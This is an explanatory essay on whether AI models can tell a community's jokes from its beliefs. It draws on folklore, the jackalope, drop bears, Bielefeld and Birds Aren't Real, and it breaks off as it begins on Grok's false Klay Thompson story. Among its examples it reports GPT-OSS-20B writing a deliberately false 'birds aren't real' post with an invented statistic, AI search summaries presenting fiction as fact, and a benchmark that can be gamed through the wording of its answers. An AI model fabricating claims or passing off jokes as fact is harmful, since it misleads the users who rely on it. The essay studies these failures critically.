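# Whether AI models can tell a community's jokes from its beliefs

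## How communities keep jokes and hoaxes alive, and how a model comes across them

A shared joke is a false claim that members of a community repeat, knowing it is false and expecting other members to know this too. Australians warn visitors about drop bears, Germans insist that the city of Bielefeld does not exist, and a Wyoming chamber of commerce issues hunting licences for a rabbit with antlers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text in which people present such claims as if they were true, and many also look up web pages that do the same. People who do not know that a claim is a joke can now ask a chatbot instead of a local, and to answer them well, the chatbot has to recognise the joke as well as know which animals exist.

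The antlered rabbit is the jackalope. By the usual account it dates from 1932, when Douglas Herrick of Douglas, Wyoming, and his brother came back from hunting and tossed a dead jackrabbit into their taxidermy shop, where it landed beside a pair of deer antlers. They mounted the two together and sold the mount for $10 to a man who displayed it in a local hotel. Taxidermists have made many thousands since. The town has an eight-foot statue and an annual Jackalope Days. Its jackalope hunting licence is valid from midnight to 2 a.m. on 31 June, for hunters with an IQ above 50 but not over 72. People keep adding to the animal's natural history, saying that it breeds only during lightning flashes, that whiskey will lure it, and that it used to sing along with cowboys at the campfire, usually as a tenor.

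Anyone explaining such a claim to a stranger has to say whether it is true, whether members of the community say it, and whether they believe it. Jackalopes don't exist, and members of the community say they do without believing it, which makes the claim a shared joke rather than an error.

Two other claims about horned rabbits look much the same on paper, but neither was a joke. In the sixteenth century the naturalist Conrad Gessner wrote that horned hares lived in Saxony, and serious books on animals repeated the claim, often with the same pictures, into the eighteenth century. The claim was false, but people believed it. In the 1930s, people in Iowa and Kansas talked about "horned" rabbits that did exist. Richard Shope, a physician, examined some of them and in 1933 described the virus that makes hornlike tumours grow on their heads and bodies.

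A model can confuse what people say, what they believe and what is true, and each confusion produces a different mistake. If it treats people repeating a claim as evidence that the claim is true, it will state the joke as fact, and may advise a hiker to wear stovepipes on both legs to avoid being gored by a jackalope. If it treats the repetition as evidence of belief, it will report that residents of Douglas believe in an antlered rabbit, which is false and slightly insulting. A model can also assume that anyone who made an absurd claim was joking, and so mistake Gessner, who wrote about horned hares in earnest, for a humorist. This mistake is easy to miss because it looks sophisticated to a modern reader. A model that avoids all of these mistakes can still be of little use if it only says that jackalopes do not exist. A tourist holding a jackalope hunting licence for 31 June probably suspected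 that already, and would like to know why a chamber of commerce printed it.

### Tall tales and who is in on them

Folklorists have argued for more than a century about how stories relate to truth and belief. They call a story like the jackalope's a tall tale, meaning one told with a straight face whose exaggeration insiders are meant to recognise. *Tall Tales and Sketches of the Old Southwest* quotes the literary scholar Carolyn Brown's definition of the form as "comic fiction disguised as fact".

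Scholars differ on what the teller of a tall tale intends. Dorson (1968), in *Legends and Tall Tales*, distinguished legends from tall tales by the teller's intention. Someone telling a legend wants listeners to believe it, however fantastic it is, while someone telling a tall tale is trying to deceive them, however solemn the tale. *Tall Stories*, an encyclopedia article on the American genre, says instead that tellers did not expect anyone to believe them unless they were tricking a tenderfoot, a newcomer to the West.

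Both accounts seem right, for different listeners. *The Tall Tale in American Folklore and Literature* (Brown, 1989) describes the tall tale as a challenge and an entertainment that also binds a group together by, in the words of a summary of the book, "flaunting the peculiar knowledge and experiences of group members". Someone who has lived around jackrabbits hears the exaggeration and enjoys seeing how long the teller can keep it up, while a newcomer at the same bar takes the story as a factual report about wildlife. The same sentence can therefore be a performance for one listener and a hoax for another, a hoax being a false claim presented as true so that someone will believe it, at least for a while.

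This also helps explain why such jokes last. Every new arrival gives the insiders a reason to tell the story again, and the joke can bring in money. The folklorist John Gutowski counted Douglas among the American towns that used a hoax and press coverage to draw attention to themselves, then set up a festival to maintain the association. Respectable institutions also play along, so trusting newspapers and historians, which is usually sensible, doesn't protect a reader from being fooled here. The Wyoming House of Representatives voted 45 to 12 in 2005 to make the jackalope the state's official mythological creature, though the bill died before the Senate took it up. *The New York Times* reported that shops in Douglas sell jackalope milk, and questioned whether the milk was authentic because milking a jackalope is notoriously risky. The historian Walker Wyman gave the animal four pages and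 a Latin name in a 1978 book, and cited the "Hongkong" labels on mounted heads in barrooms as evidence that it had spread widely.

The wording of a claim doesn't settle whether it is a joke, because the same marvel can be sincere in one century and a joke in the next. Dorson traces the American tall tale back to the reports of seventeenth-century travellers, who wanted to tell the truth but also knew that readers at home wanted wonders. Chroniclers of the colonies described a snake whose venomous tail withered a locust tree within eight hours, an oyster as big as a ship's cabin, and bears that slept through the winter sucking their paws for nourishment. The bears did sleep through the winter, but they didn't feed on their paws. By the nineteenth century storytellers were telling marvels like these as jokes. A jestbook of 1808 already describes a liars' contest, in which one man tells of a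 dog that ran into a sapling and split in two. Its owner stuck the halves together so hastily that two legs pointed up, and from then on the dog hunted tirelessly by flipping over whenever one pair got tired. The dog story is obviously a joke, but a reader who has only the sentence about the snake and the tree cannot tell whether a worried settler or a practised liar wrote it. A cue would help, meaning anything in or around a text from which a reader can tell not to take it literally, such as a date, a source, a reply from someone else or an absurd detail.

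### Legends and the argument over belief

Insiders either believe a tall tale or they don't, but belief is less clear-cut for legends, which are stories told as possibly true. Dorson required that the teller and many people in the community regard a legend as true. Other folklorists require less. Doyle (2006), in *"legend" = fascinating true story*, explained to a linguistics mailing list that a legend need not be false and that the teller need not believe it, as long as people tell it as if they did. Linda Dégh and Andrew Vázsonyi, whose 1971 work changed how the field defined the genre, treated a legend as a process rather than a text. Someone tells the story, someone else objects, a third person has heard it differently, and this debate about belief makes the story a legend.

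If that is right, "do they believe it?" sometimes has no one-word answer for a whole community, and with half-held traditions such as the Icelandic elves it may not have one even for a single person. In *Exploring Everyday Ethos*, Burger and Anemaet (2011) looked at Dutch web forum discussions of drink spiking, a danger that many young people feared and that some forensic experts put down largely to unacknowledged drinking. They report 503 arguments from 54 threads. Debunking arguments such as "it's an urban legend" made up 51.3 per cent. Another 24 per cent came down to "it happened to me", and 21.3 per cent to "you never know", the position that the story could be true and that caution is little trouble anyway. Fervent belief accounted for 3.4 per cent. A chatbot would be wrong to sum up these forums as either believing in an epidemic of spiking or laughing it off. A summary is most likely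 to leave out the "you never know" group, since its members have not committed themselves on whether the story is true.

The word "legend" is also a problem. Oring (1990), in *Legend, Truth, News*, argued that the disbelief of the scholar who collects a story is what marks it as a legend, and that the whole category would become news if folklorists suspended that disbelief. *Fake News in the Contemporary Legend Dynamic* (2018) likewise urges folklorists to stop using "legend" to signal scepticism and to study legend-telling as a way communities try to establish facts. This matters for chatbots because "according to local legend" is a convenient phrase for them, but it hints that the claim is false without making clear whether anybody in the place believes it.

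People's statements about what *other* people believe are also weak evidence. *Discursive Shifts in Legends from Demonization to Fictionalization* (Valk, 2015) describes how, as Enlightenment ideas spread in Estonia, people stopped telling supernatural stories as their own experiences and began attributing them to the superstitious folk of the past or the backward inhabitants of the next village. Much of the written testimony that "they believe it over there" may have originated this way. A model that learns from such testimony can copy its mistake of calling jokers believers.

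### Sounding true

Elliott Oring examined how sincere people sound in 2008, and Burger and Anemaet describe the part of that account that concerns the teller's credibility, which has four elements. The first is the authority of the source. The second is risk. A doctor who tells a ghost story risks a reputation for scientific sobriety, so listeners find the story more plausible. The third is distance, since something that happened to the teller is more convincing than something that happened to somebody's cousin. The "friend of a friend" is a compromise that lends some credibility while leaving the teller unaccountable for the details. The fourth is good judgment, which tellers show by conceding that they may sound crazy, mentioning that they used to be sceptics, admitting what they don't know, and describing checks they made, such as waving their arms to be sure that the ghost was not their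 own reflection.

Burger and Anemaet built a longer list of such techniques and counted them in 234 of the longer messages from 25 spiking discussions. They found 217 uses, 173 by believers and 44 by debunkers, and the most common technique was the first-hand story. They argue that believers use more of these techniques because the burden of proof is on them, so they must work harder to seem sensible. The counts are rough. In the last pilot test, the two coders found no examples of three of the twelve techniques, and they agreed on whether believers were stressing their own expertise barely more often than chance. Even so, the difference is large enough that believers probably did use the techniques more than debunkers.

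But the techniques show only that someone wants to be believed. Roald Dahl used to entertain dinner guests with urban legends told as personal experiences. Oring cites another teller who told a ghost story in the third person and a month later told it as his or her own experience. Someone lying with a straight face will supply first-hand detail, a modest admission of doubt and a reality check because these make the story believable. A reader or model that treats them as signs of sincerity can therefore be fooled by a good tall tale.

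### "This is play"

Insiders can still tell jokes from reports, usually without effort, so they must be using something besides the words. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson saw a simple case of this in January 1952, when he watched two young monkeys play at a San Francisco zoo. Bateson (1972) writes in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* that their actions were similar to those of combat but not the same, and that a human onlooker could plainly see the monkeys did not take them for combat. He concluded that the animals must be exchanging some signal that amounts to "this is play".

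That signal is about the other signals. A playful nip stands for a bite, but not for the attack that a bite would mean. Bateson separates the bare sign of a mood (a real bite), the action that imitates it (the nip), and the message that lets the receiver tell the two apart. That message sets up what Bateson calls a frame, by analogy with a picture frame, which signals that the painting should not be interpreted in the same way as the wallpaper around it. In Douglas, part of the frame is on the licence, in the date and the IQ limits, and the rest is in the room, in the grin, the other customers and the stuffed head over the bar.

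Two more of Bateson's observations apply to jokes that spread beyond their original audience. The first is that most framing messages are implicit. People rarely announce that they are joking, and doing so spoils the joke. The second is that frames can fail. In a peace-making ceremony in the Andaman Islands, each side could freely strike the other, and the ceremony turned into a battle if people mistook the ritual blows for real ones. Bateson also describes a more complicated game built around the question "Is this play?", with the hazing of initiates as an example. Teasing a tourist about jackalopes looks like a mild version, in which insiders withhold the frame on purpose because the tourist's uncertainty is most of the fun.

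Online, the cues that mark a joke are often left out by accident. In 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian web forum, one participant said it was a good thing another had included a winking face, because people might otherwise have thought the post was serious. A member named Nathan Poe replied that without a wink or another obvious sign, nobody could parody a creationist without at least one reader mistaking it for the real thing. Internet users generalised this into Poe's law, which holds that without a clear indication of the author's intent, some readers will mistake a parody of an extreme view for a sincere statement of it.

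Poe's law is an adage, not a measured result, and it fits some jokes better than others. It depends on sincere people saying things as extreme as the parody. Where many do, absurdity no longer helps readers recognize a joke, and they can mistake a parodist for a believer or a believer for a parodist. Hardly anyone sincerely believes that rabbits mate only in thunderstorms, so a reader who knows enough about rabbits can still tell from the absurdity that the claim is a joke.

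### Two routes into a model

A language model comes across all this material as text, and by two routes that preserve different things.

The first is training. Developers collect documents, largely from the web, strip out menus and layout, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. This rewards recognizing what kind of text is being continued, but it doesn't sort claims into true and false. The likely continuation of a gift-shop postcard about the jackalope involves lightning and whiskey, while that of an encyclopedia entry is "a mythical animal of North American folklore". A model that predicts both well has learned something about the difference between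 postcards and encyclopedias, which is a fair part of what an insider knows. Developers then train the model further to answer questions helpfully and accurately, which requires it to give an answer of its own instead of continuing a document.

Training data preserves very little about any single occasion. The speaker's face and tone of voice are lost, and the text identifies the speaker and the audience, such as a fellow rancher or a newcomer, only if someone wrote that down. Replies survive if they are in the same document as the claim, but if the collection process saved a post without its thread, the model sees the claim without the laughing replies. But a model may see the jackalope in thousands of documents, including many by people who explain the joke to outsiders. No such documents exist for a joke that someone invented last week, and there may never be many for one that insiders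 don't bother to explain.

The other route is retrieval. When a user asks a question, a search system fetches web pages or posts, and software gives their text to the model together with the question. The model's parameters do not change, and it composes its answer from that text and what it retained from training. Retrieval can keep details that training tends to lose, such as the page's address, title and date, and sometimes the author's name. It could also include the replies, but the system often passes on only an extract, which may leave out the comments, the notice that the site publishes satire, or the author's long record of similar jokes.

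Retrieval also gives the model only a few pages that match the question, and a question that takes a joke for granted tends to match pages that do the same. Someone who asks how jackalopes breed will tend to get pages that play along, because people who write seriously about folklore have less to say on that subject than people who keep up the joke. If the software also instructs the model to base its answer on the pages supplied, one deadpan page can outweigh a great deal of background knowledge.

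Folklorists met a version of this problem when they moved stories from speech into print. Valk observes that legends in archives and books look like short, simple texts, although they always have a hidden context, and that moving them into a new medium can make them more or less credible. Estonian archivists responded by labelling each record with the parish, the collector and the year. A joke in a chatbot's reply has also moved into a new medium, but usually without such a label, so the reader sees it in the same calm tone and format as a factual answer.

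### What it means for a model to believe something

In the sense that experiments can use, a model believes a claim if it answers and reasons consistently as if the claim were true. Writing about lightning and tenor voices when a user asks for a comic postcard about jackalopes doesn't show belief. A model believes in jackalopes, in every way that matters to the person relying on it, if it lists them among the mammals of Wyoming, allows for them when planning a wildlife survey, treats a mounted head as a natural specimen, and holds to all this when a user objects. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, so belief in this sense comes in degrees. This definition concerns behaviour rather than the model's inner life, but researchers can also use probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to test what information those activations carry.

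By this standard, if a model repeats a joke from a retrieved page but answers correctly once the page is removed, it has not come to believe the joke. The first answer still misleads the user, but the fault is in how the system selects and weighs pages. Retraining the model on the facts about rabbits would do little, since it already has them.

The same test applies to claims about people. "Jackalopes live in Wyoming" and "people in Douglas believe that jackalopes live in Wyoming" are separate claims, and a model can firmly reject the first while answering and reasoning as if the second were true. Asking the model only whether jackalopes exist would not reveal this.

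## Drop bears, Bielefeld and Birds Aren't Real: old jokes that have been explained in print

Drop bears, the Bielefeld conspiracy and Birds Aren't Real are among the best-documented shared jokes. Journalists have explained them so often that a model should recognize them easily. Models that fail on these are unlikely to recognize jokes that nobody has explained.

### Drop bears

The drop bear is supposed to be a meat-eating relative of the koala that drops out of trees onto people. Westcott's CNN feature *Drop bears* describes how the joke usually goes. An Australian mentions drop bears to a tourist who is about to set off into the bush. The tourist asks what they are and, after hearing the answer, walks along looking nervously upwards. According to Westcott, no Australian believes in the animal.

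Nobody knows who started the drop bear joke. Ian Coate, who founded the website Mythic Australia, remembers a scout leader in the early 1970s using drop bears to stop children wandering away from camp. Other people credit a sketch on Paul Hogan's television show in which koalas leap from the trees and savage him. The earliest newspaper example the National Library of Australia has found is a 1982 message in the 21st-birthday column of *The Canberra Times*, advising someone called TAM to beware of drop bears in future. A Sydney band had named itself the Drop Bears the year before. Its co-founder Johnny Batchelor recalls that when the band visited radio stations around Australia, the first question was almost always what a drop bear was, so the joke probably wasn't known nationally yet. It seems to have first fooled Australian children, some of whom presumably believed it for a while.

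By the late 1980s, when Coate was in the army, soldiers were telling the drop bear story to visiting British and American troops. When the visitors asked about snakes and spiders, the Australians told them to worry about drop bears instead and threw them a jar of Vegemite to smear on their faces. The visitors took a few days to catch on. Bundaberg Rum built an advertisement around the joke in 2004, and *Australian Geographic* ran an April Fools' article in 2013 about a study showing that drop bears target tourists. In 2020 staff at a wildlife park played the joke on a British television reporter by dressing her in heavy protective gear and handing her a koala.

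The Australian Museum has an online entry for the drop bear, a fictional animal it calls *Thylarctos plummetus*. In August 2026, the entry said that the animal weighs 120 kg, has coarse orange fur, waits up to four hours for its prey and drops as much as eight metres onto it. It also said that nobody encounters drop bears near roads or houses, which would explain the lack of sightings. It listed forks in the hair, and Vegemite or toothpaste behind the ears, as things walkers may try for protection, and correctly added that there is no evidence that any of these work.

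The museum's writers do leave cues, such as the words "legend" and "urban legend", and near the end they concede that the drop bear "may be a myth". But they never say outright that Australians tell the story to tease people. They also move straight on to *Thylacoleo carnifex*, an extinct marsupial predator that weighed twice as much as an average person and could probably climb. It was a real animal, and the museum shows a scan of its skull with the catalogue numbers of the fossils.

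News coverage of *Thylacoleo* has made the written record on drop bears less clear. *Giant Flesh-Eating Koala of Legend Was Real* (Black, 2016), a *National Geographic* article, opens with the warning that a tourist would hear and calls it nonsense at the start of the next paragraph. If a search system cuts the article off after its first paragraph, a model receives the headline and the warning without the correction. In November 2025, The Independent's *Mythical ‘carnivorous koala’ once did indeed roam Australia, scientists find* reported that "a version of" the drop bear had lived on the continent until about 40,000 years ago. *Thylacoleo* was a real animal with some resemblance to the drop bear, but someone who saw only the headlines would think the tourist warning was partly true.

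### Bielefeld and Acre

The Bielefeld joke is the reverse, because Germans say that a real city doesn't exist. Achim Held published the "Bielefeld conspiracy" on the internet in 1994, and it became known all over Germany, to the annoyance of people who live in the city. The city's marketing company, Bielefeld Marketing, ran a campaign based on the joke for its 25th anniversary. *Die #Bielefeldmillion*, the company's own record of the campaign, describes a preview in a disused bank vault under the city centre, with Held as guest of honour. The next day, 21 August 2019, the mayor offered a million euros to anyone who could prove beyond dispute that Bielefeld does not exist.

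About 2,000 people, some from as far away as New Zealand, sent in attempts to prove that Bielefeld does not exist, and the longest ran to 18 pages. Maurice Béringuier used symbolic logic to show that the city could never pay the prize, because payment would require proof that the city does not exist, and a city that does not exist cannot pay anyone. That argument is valid, but he then assumed the converse without justification, that if nobody is paid there is no Bielefeld, and regretted that his proof would therefore earn him nothing. Christian Diers searched the historical literature and found no founding charter for the town that Count Hermann of Ravensberg supposedly established in 1214. He concluded that without a valid administrative act there was no city. The organisers published refutations of the most elaborate attempts, written with help from the city archive and the university's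 mathematics and physics faculties.

A model that retrieves one of these proofs gets a text with a thesis, definitions, historical quotations and a rebuttal from a university. Apart from the absurd conclusion, little in the wording marks it as a joke. The result isn't clearly marked as one either. On 17 September 2019 the mayor announced that nobody had proved the city doesn't exist, declared the people of Bielefeld the winners and said goodbye to the conspiracy, and the city gave it a small memorial. A model that took this at face value could miss the joke and report, more or less accurately, that a German city had officially ended a conspiracy theory.

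In a telephone survey by the research firm Kantar, 43 per cent of respondents had heard of the campaign and 44 per cent thought it good or very good. The published results don't cover whether respondents believed Bielefeld exists, presumably because nobody thought that was in doubt.

Brazilians have a similar joke that Acre, a state in the far west of the country, either does not exist or has dinosaurs living in it. In 2018 a videographer there put on a two-metre inflatable dinosaur costume and became famous online, and in 2020 the state's tourism secretary polled the public about putting dinosaur sculptures at the state's entrance. Researchers who have written about the joke connect it with the national government's history of neglecting Acre and with media coverage that leaves out the state's past. An outsider who learns only that Brazilians find Acre funny would miss this connection, which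 people in Acre might want mentioned.

### Birds Aren't Real

Peter McIndoe started Birds Aren't Real in Memphis, Tennessee, in January 2017. He saw counter-protesters at a women's march, wrote "Birds Aren't Real" on a poster and improvised a conspiracy theory among them, and a video of this went viral. According to the fuller version of the theory, the government killed every bird in the US between 1959 and 1971 and replaced them with surveillance drones, which recharge on power lines and track cars by leaving droppings on them. Supporters held rallies, put up a billboard and bought clothing with the slogan "If it flies, it spies".

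McIndoe stayed in character for years. In a 2019 television interview, he took offence when the reporter asked whether the movement was satire, saying nobody would ask that of people who think birds are real. He didn't publicly admit until 2021 that he believed none of it. In 2022 he told *60 Minutes* that the idea was to give people a safe place to laugh at misinformation together instead of being frightened by it.

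Unlike drop bears, Birds Aren't Real has a known founder, who confirmed in 2021 that it was a joke, four years after it began. In a large amount of earlier text and video, he insists that he is serious. The main exception is a 2017 Facebook post in which he called it a satirical movement. If a model's search returns the 2019 interview and nothing later, the founder's own word will look like strong evidence that the belief is sincere.

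### Why a model should get these right

As with the jackalope, a model will have been trained on many articles that explain these jokes, as well as on the jokes themselves. These articles usually cover in a few lines whether the claim is true, what people say about it and what they believe. Westcott writes that drop bears do not exist, that almost any Australian will describe a close encounter with one, and that all of them will be lying. A model trained on a few dozen such articles doesn't have to infer whether Australians believe in drop bears.

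The form of the question matters too. Explainers answer "Are drop bears real?", but most people who answer "What do drop bears eat?" or "How do jackalopes breed?" are keeping the joke going. Models should therefore do well on the first question, somewhat worse on the second, and probably worse still on a joke like Acre, where much of the explaining is in Portuguese.

### What models have answered

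There are benchmarks for misconceptions and for conspiracy theories, but apparently no published test asks a range of models about drop bears, Bielefeld or Birds Aren't Real and scores how they describe the people who tell these jokes. The available evidence is a handful of answers that appeared in work on other subjects.

The most direct example is in *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), which studied how firmly models stand behind answers that they themselves rate as false. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was instructed to give a factually incorrect answer to a user who asked for an enthusiastic blog post on why birds are not real. It wrote an article about "flying spy drones" and invented the statistic that bird sightings fell by nearly forty per cent within weeks of 11 September 2001. When asked how likely the answer was to be correct, it chose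 the lowest category. Its reasoning described the idea as "obviously false" and "basically conspiracy theory".

So the model recognized that birds exist, but the parts of its reasoning that Asad and colleagues print never mention that Birds Aren't Real is a joke. This is weak evidence that the model missed the joke. It may well have recognized it, since it was following an order to answer falsely and nobody asked it who believes the claim. The prompt came from the disinformation portion of MASK, a benchmark for honesty in models, so the benchmark's builders had apparently filed a well-known piece of satire with material meant to deceive. The user in the prompt claims to feel "very strongly" about the birds, which a fan of the joke would also write.

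In a second example, Ryan wrote *Drop Bears, Australia and an Enduring Prank on Non-Aussies*, an undated HowStuffWorks article, with the help of an unnamed AI system, and an editor checked it. The article correctly explains that drop bears are a prank Australians play on newcomers, but it is less reliable on the details. It says *The Canberra Times* once warned that drop bears might be lurking in the bush, which sounds like a newspaper report, but the 1982 item that Westcott describes was a birthday greeting. It also traces the joke to early settlers in "Sydney or South Wales", presumably meaning New South Wales. There's no way to tell whether the AI or the people introduced these errors. The birthday greeting shows how a summary can lose a cue even when the writer understands the joke. Without the detail that it appeared in the "21st Birthdays column", a private joke between friends reads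 like a newspaper's warning about a real animal.

AI can also mistake well-known fiction for fact. The SCP Foundation is a long-running collaborative fiction project in which fans write numbered, official-looking files on supernatural objects and creatures. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, were presenting some of these creatures as real. When Digital Trends repeated the searches, some of the answers correctly used the word "fictional". Many texts explain what SCP is, so a lack of explanation can't be the whole cause. Searching for a single creature by number is likely to bring up pages written as if it were real, as with the drop bear's diet.

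Models can also mistakenly describe a real city as made up, which is the premise of the Bielefeld joke. In May 2025 a man who had gone to high school in Aurora, Illinois, asked several chatbots where the film *Wayne's World* takes place. Google's AI Overview and Perplexity both described Aurora as a fictional town. ChatGPT correctly answered that the film is set in a fictionalised version of Aurora.

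### Myths that people believe

The nearest systematic evidence concerns claims that people sincerely believe. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, took 50 false statements from a book on popular psychology, such as "We only use 10% of our brains", and asked four models to label each one true or false and then explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 called 8 per cent of them true, Llama 3.3 22 per cent and GPT-4o 24 per cent. For comparison, the paper used human results of 63 and 51 per cent from an earlier study of psychology students. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

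Koopman and Zuccon then varied the prompts. Putting "I truly believe" in front of a myth generally made models more likely to accept it, and "I'm very sceptical of" made them less likely. Adding one passage from a general collection of web text usually reduced acceptance, to zero for Llama 4, although Gemini's rose from 8 to 10 per cent.

Their last experiment is the most relevant to jokes. The researchers told a model to write a short passage explaining why each myth was true, without mentioning any reason for doubt, and then supplied that passage as if a search had found it. Acceptance of the myths rose to 65 per cent for Llama 3.3, 51 per cent for Gemini and 41 per cent for GPT-4o, while Llama 4 stayed at 4 per cent. When the passage instead explained why the statement was a myth, three of the models accepted none and GPT-4o accepted 8 per cent. So the models could produce the refutations,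 but most still accepted many of the myths when given a one-sided passage. People write straight-faced jokes in much the same way, explaining why something is true without mentioning that it might be false. The museum's drop bear entry is less one-sided, because it uses the word "myth". False claims about psychology also sound much more plausible than a koala the size of a leopard, so a model that accepted the myth that we use only ten per cent of our brains may still reject the drop bear.

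The scores need some caution because the correct answer is always "False", so a program that rejected every statement would get a perfect score. Some of the statements are also arguable. For example, a model could agree that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm without being gullible.

More importantly, a good answer describes the people who repeat a myth differently from those who share a joke. Most people who repeat the claim about the brain believe it, so "many people think this, but it's false" is a good reply. The same reply about drop bears would wrongly imply that Australians believe in them, even though it's right that the animal doesn't exist. A model could reject all 50 myths and still make that mistake every time. Training on debunked misconceptions might even make the mistake more likely, if it has taught the model to treat every popular falsehood as something people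 need to be talked out of, but nobody appears to have checked this.

TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2022) has the same limitation. Its 817 questions in 38 categories were for years the standard test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) prints some of its conspiracy questions with an older model's answers, before and after researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more truthful. The reference answer to what happened to Paul McCartney on 9 November 1966 is that nothing in particular happened, and the answer for Avril Lavigne is the same. Both answers are correct, but neither would help someone who had just heard the rumour that the singer died and a lookalike took over.

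The scoring did not allow for humour. When asked what happens if you wear a tinfoil hat, the unadjusted model answered, "You will look like a Martian". This is quite a good answer, but it was scored as untrue. After the adjustment, the model wrote that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart. This was scored as an improvement in truthfulness, although the two composers worked in Vienna at the same time and knew each other. A correct statement of where and when Lavigne was born was scored as false.

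The test is also easy to game. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers found in 2025 that a model could do well on the multiple-choice version by spotting the odd one out, without reading the question. A new version of TruthfulQA, released in response, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. In September 2026 Namjoo and colleagues showed that the wording in this version still hints at which answer is correct. They measured six features of each of its 1,580 answers: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with one, how often it hedges, its length, its average word length and how varied its words are. A simple statistical classifier given only those six numbers sorted answers into correct and incorrect with 68.9 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Most of the signal came from negation, and dropping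 the negation count alone lowered accuracy to 62.5 per cent. The researchers then removed the pairs whose wording hinted most strongly at the answer, which left a cleaner set of 476.

As they point out, correct answers to questions about misconceptions tend to contain a "no". A benchmark made up only of shared jokes would have a worse version of this problem, because "No, that's a local joke" would always be right. A model that called everything strange a joke would get full marks, but it would also wrongly tell people that Conrad Gessner was joking about horned hares. A useful test would have to mix drop bears with odd things that people sincerely believe and odd things that are true, such as *Thylacoleo*. It would also need questions like "Does Bielefeld exist?", where the correct answer is yes.

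### What to tell a tourist

Suppose a tourist in Queensland asks a chatbot, "My guide says to watch out for drop bears. Should I be worried?" The chatbot could play along and recommend Vegemite as a repellent. It could say only that drop bears do not exist. Or it could explain that drop bears are a joke Australians play on visitors, and that the guide knows they aren't real.

Simply saying that drop bears don't exist is accurate, and it is what a really frightened tourist most urgently needs to hear. But it doesn't explain why the guide said otherwise. The tourist will probably guess that the guide is ignorant or dishonest, and acting on either guess will be awkward.

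There are some good reasons for an assistant to play along. The joke depends on the listener being unsure for a while, and if every phone can settle the question in two seconds, there may soon not be much of a joke left. Batchelor worries that the drop bear could "become bland" from overexposure on the internet, and thinks a scary story feels more real when a person tells it. Coate argues that the point is to bring people together, because the teller and the listener end up sharing the joke. An assistant that treats every tall tale as misinformation would take away some of these benefits. Playing along also does very little harm; the soldiers with Vegemite on their faces, for example, were fine.

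A chatbot is badly placed to run this prank. The guide can see the tourist's face, judge how far to take it and own up at lunch. The chatbot doesn't know whether it is writing to an amused adult or a scared nine-year-old, and it won't be there to own up later. Besides, a tourist who asks a chatbot has usually heard the story already, become suspicious and is now trying to check it. The museum's entry is fun partly because it catches people at this point. It works because everyone expects a museum to be serious, and because a museum can get away with one such page. If chatbots did the same with every local joke, people would have nowhere left to check.

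An answer that explains the joke can keep much of the fun. Coate talks about "bringing people in on a joke", and a tourist who understands the joke can go back to the guide and take part. A good reply might read: "Drop bears aren't real. Australians love warning visitors about them, and your guide is almost certainly teasing you. If you'd like to tease back, ask whether the Vegemite goes on your face or behind your ears." These three sentences cover what is true, what people say and what they believe, and the guide still gets a laugh.

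An answer that explains the joke can be preferred to one that doesn't. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) contains a written critique of two model answers about the BBC's report on the spaghetti harvest, an April Fools' broadcast from 1957. The critique favours the answer that calls the report a hoax, gives the April Fools' date and explains that many British viewers knew little about spaghetti at the time. The other answer left out that it was an April Fools' hoax. This is a single example, and the favoured answer was also more detailed. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) builds the distinction between what a narrator says and what the author believes into its instructions for explaining Australian and American satirical news. The model may run searches first. It then has to identify the real event behind the article, what the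 narrator presents on the surface, what the author actually believes, and how the gap between them produces the satire. Most of this also applies to drop bears, with the guide as both narrator and author, although the guide is counting on the tourist to miss the gap, which a satirist expects most readers to notice.

Developers' published rules support a similar conclusion. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Under those rules, Claude isn't lying when it plays a part in a role-play the user has set up, but it should not tell even a white lie to someone who is asking in earnest. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar models from misleading users by default, but allow users to ask for something different. Under either set of rules, a model can write a deadpan drop bear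 safety leaflet for an Australian who wants to surprise a cousin from Leeds, but it should answer honestly if the cousin asks whether the leaflet is true.

Questions that take the joke for granted, such as "What's the best drop bear repellent?", are awkward because an Australian might type one for fun and a worried visitor might type the same words in earnest. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports on a benchmark in which models before the third quarter of 2025 accepted nonsensical premises at least half the time, while Claude models from late 2025 challenged them in more than 70 per cent of cases. Challenging the premise is an improvement, though a model can do that and still give the flat correction. A model that took the museum's entry literally would do worse still. It might answer, "There is no evidence that any repellent works", which is accurate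 but implies that drop bears exist.

Since the model can't tell who is asking, it has to weigh one mistake against the other. If the Australian gets an explanation, the joke falls a little flat, and one more message will put it right. If the visitor gets a recommendation to use toothpaste as a repellent, they may not find out that drop bears are made up until they have told other people. A reply can also play along and then explain, by recommending Vegemite in its first sentence and saying in its second that Australians invented the animal. The explanation needs to be in plain words, because a hint is easy to miss in text, and the visitor may forward the reply to someone who never saw the question.

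## Grok's report that Klay Thompson threw bricks at houses

On 16 April 2024 the Golden State Warriors, a San Francisco basketball team, ended their season with a 118–94 loss to the Sacramento Kings. Klay Thompson, one of the Warriors' stars, missed all ten of his shots. According to Newsday (2024), he had not gone scoreless since his rookie season, and no Warriors player in at least 50 seasons had missed so many shots in a playoff game without making one. By the next morning X (formerly Twitter) was showing users a news item in which people in Sacramento accused Thompson of smashing their windows with bricks.

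Grok, an AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had written the item from users' posts when the joke about Thompson was a few hours old. By contrast, people had been writing articles explaining drop bears for decades before anyone asked a chatbot about them.

### The joke

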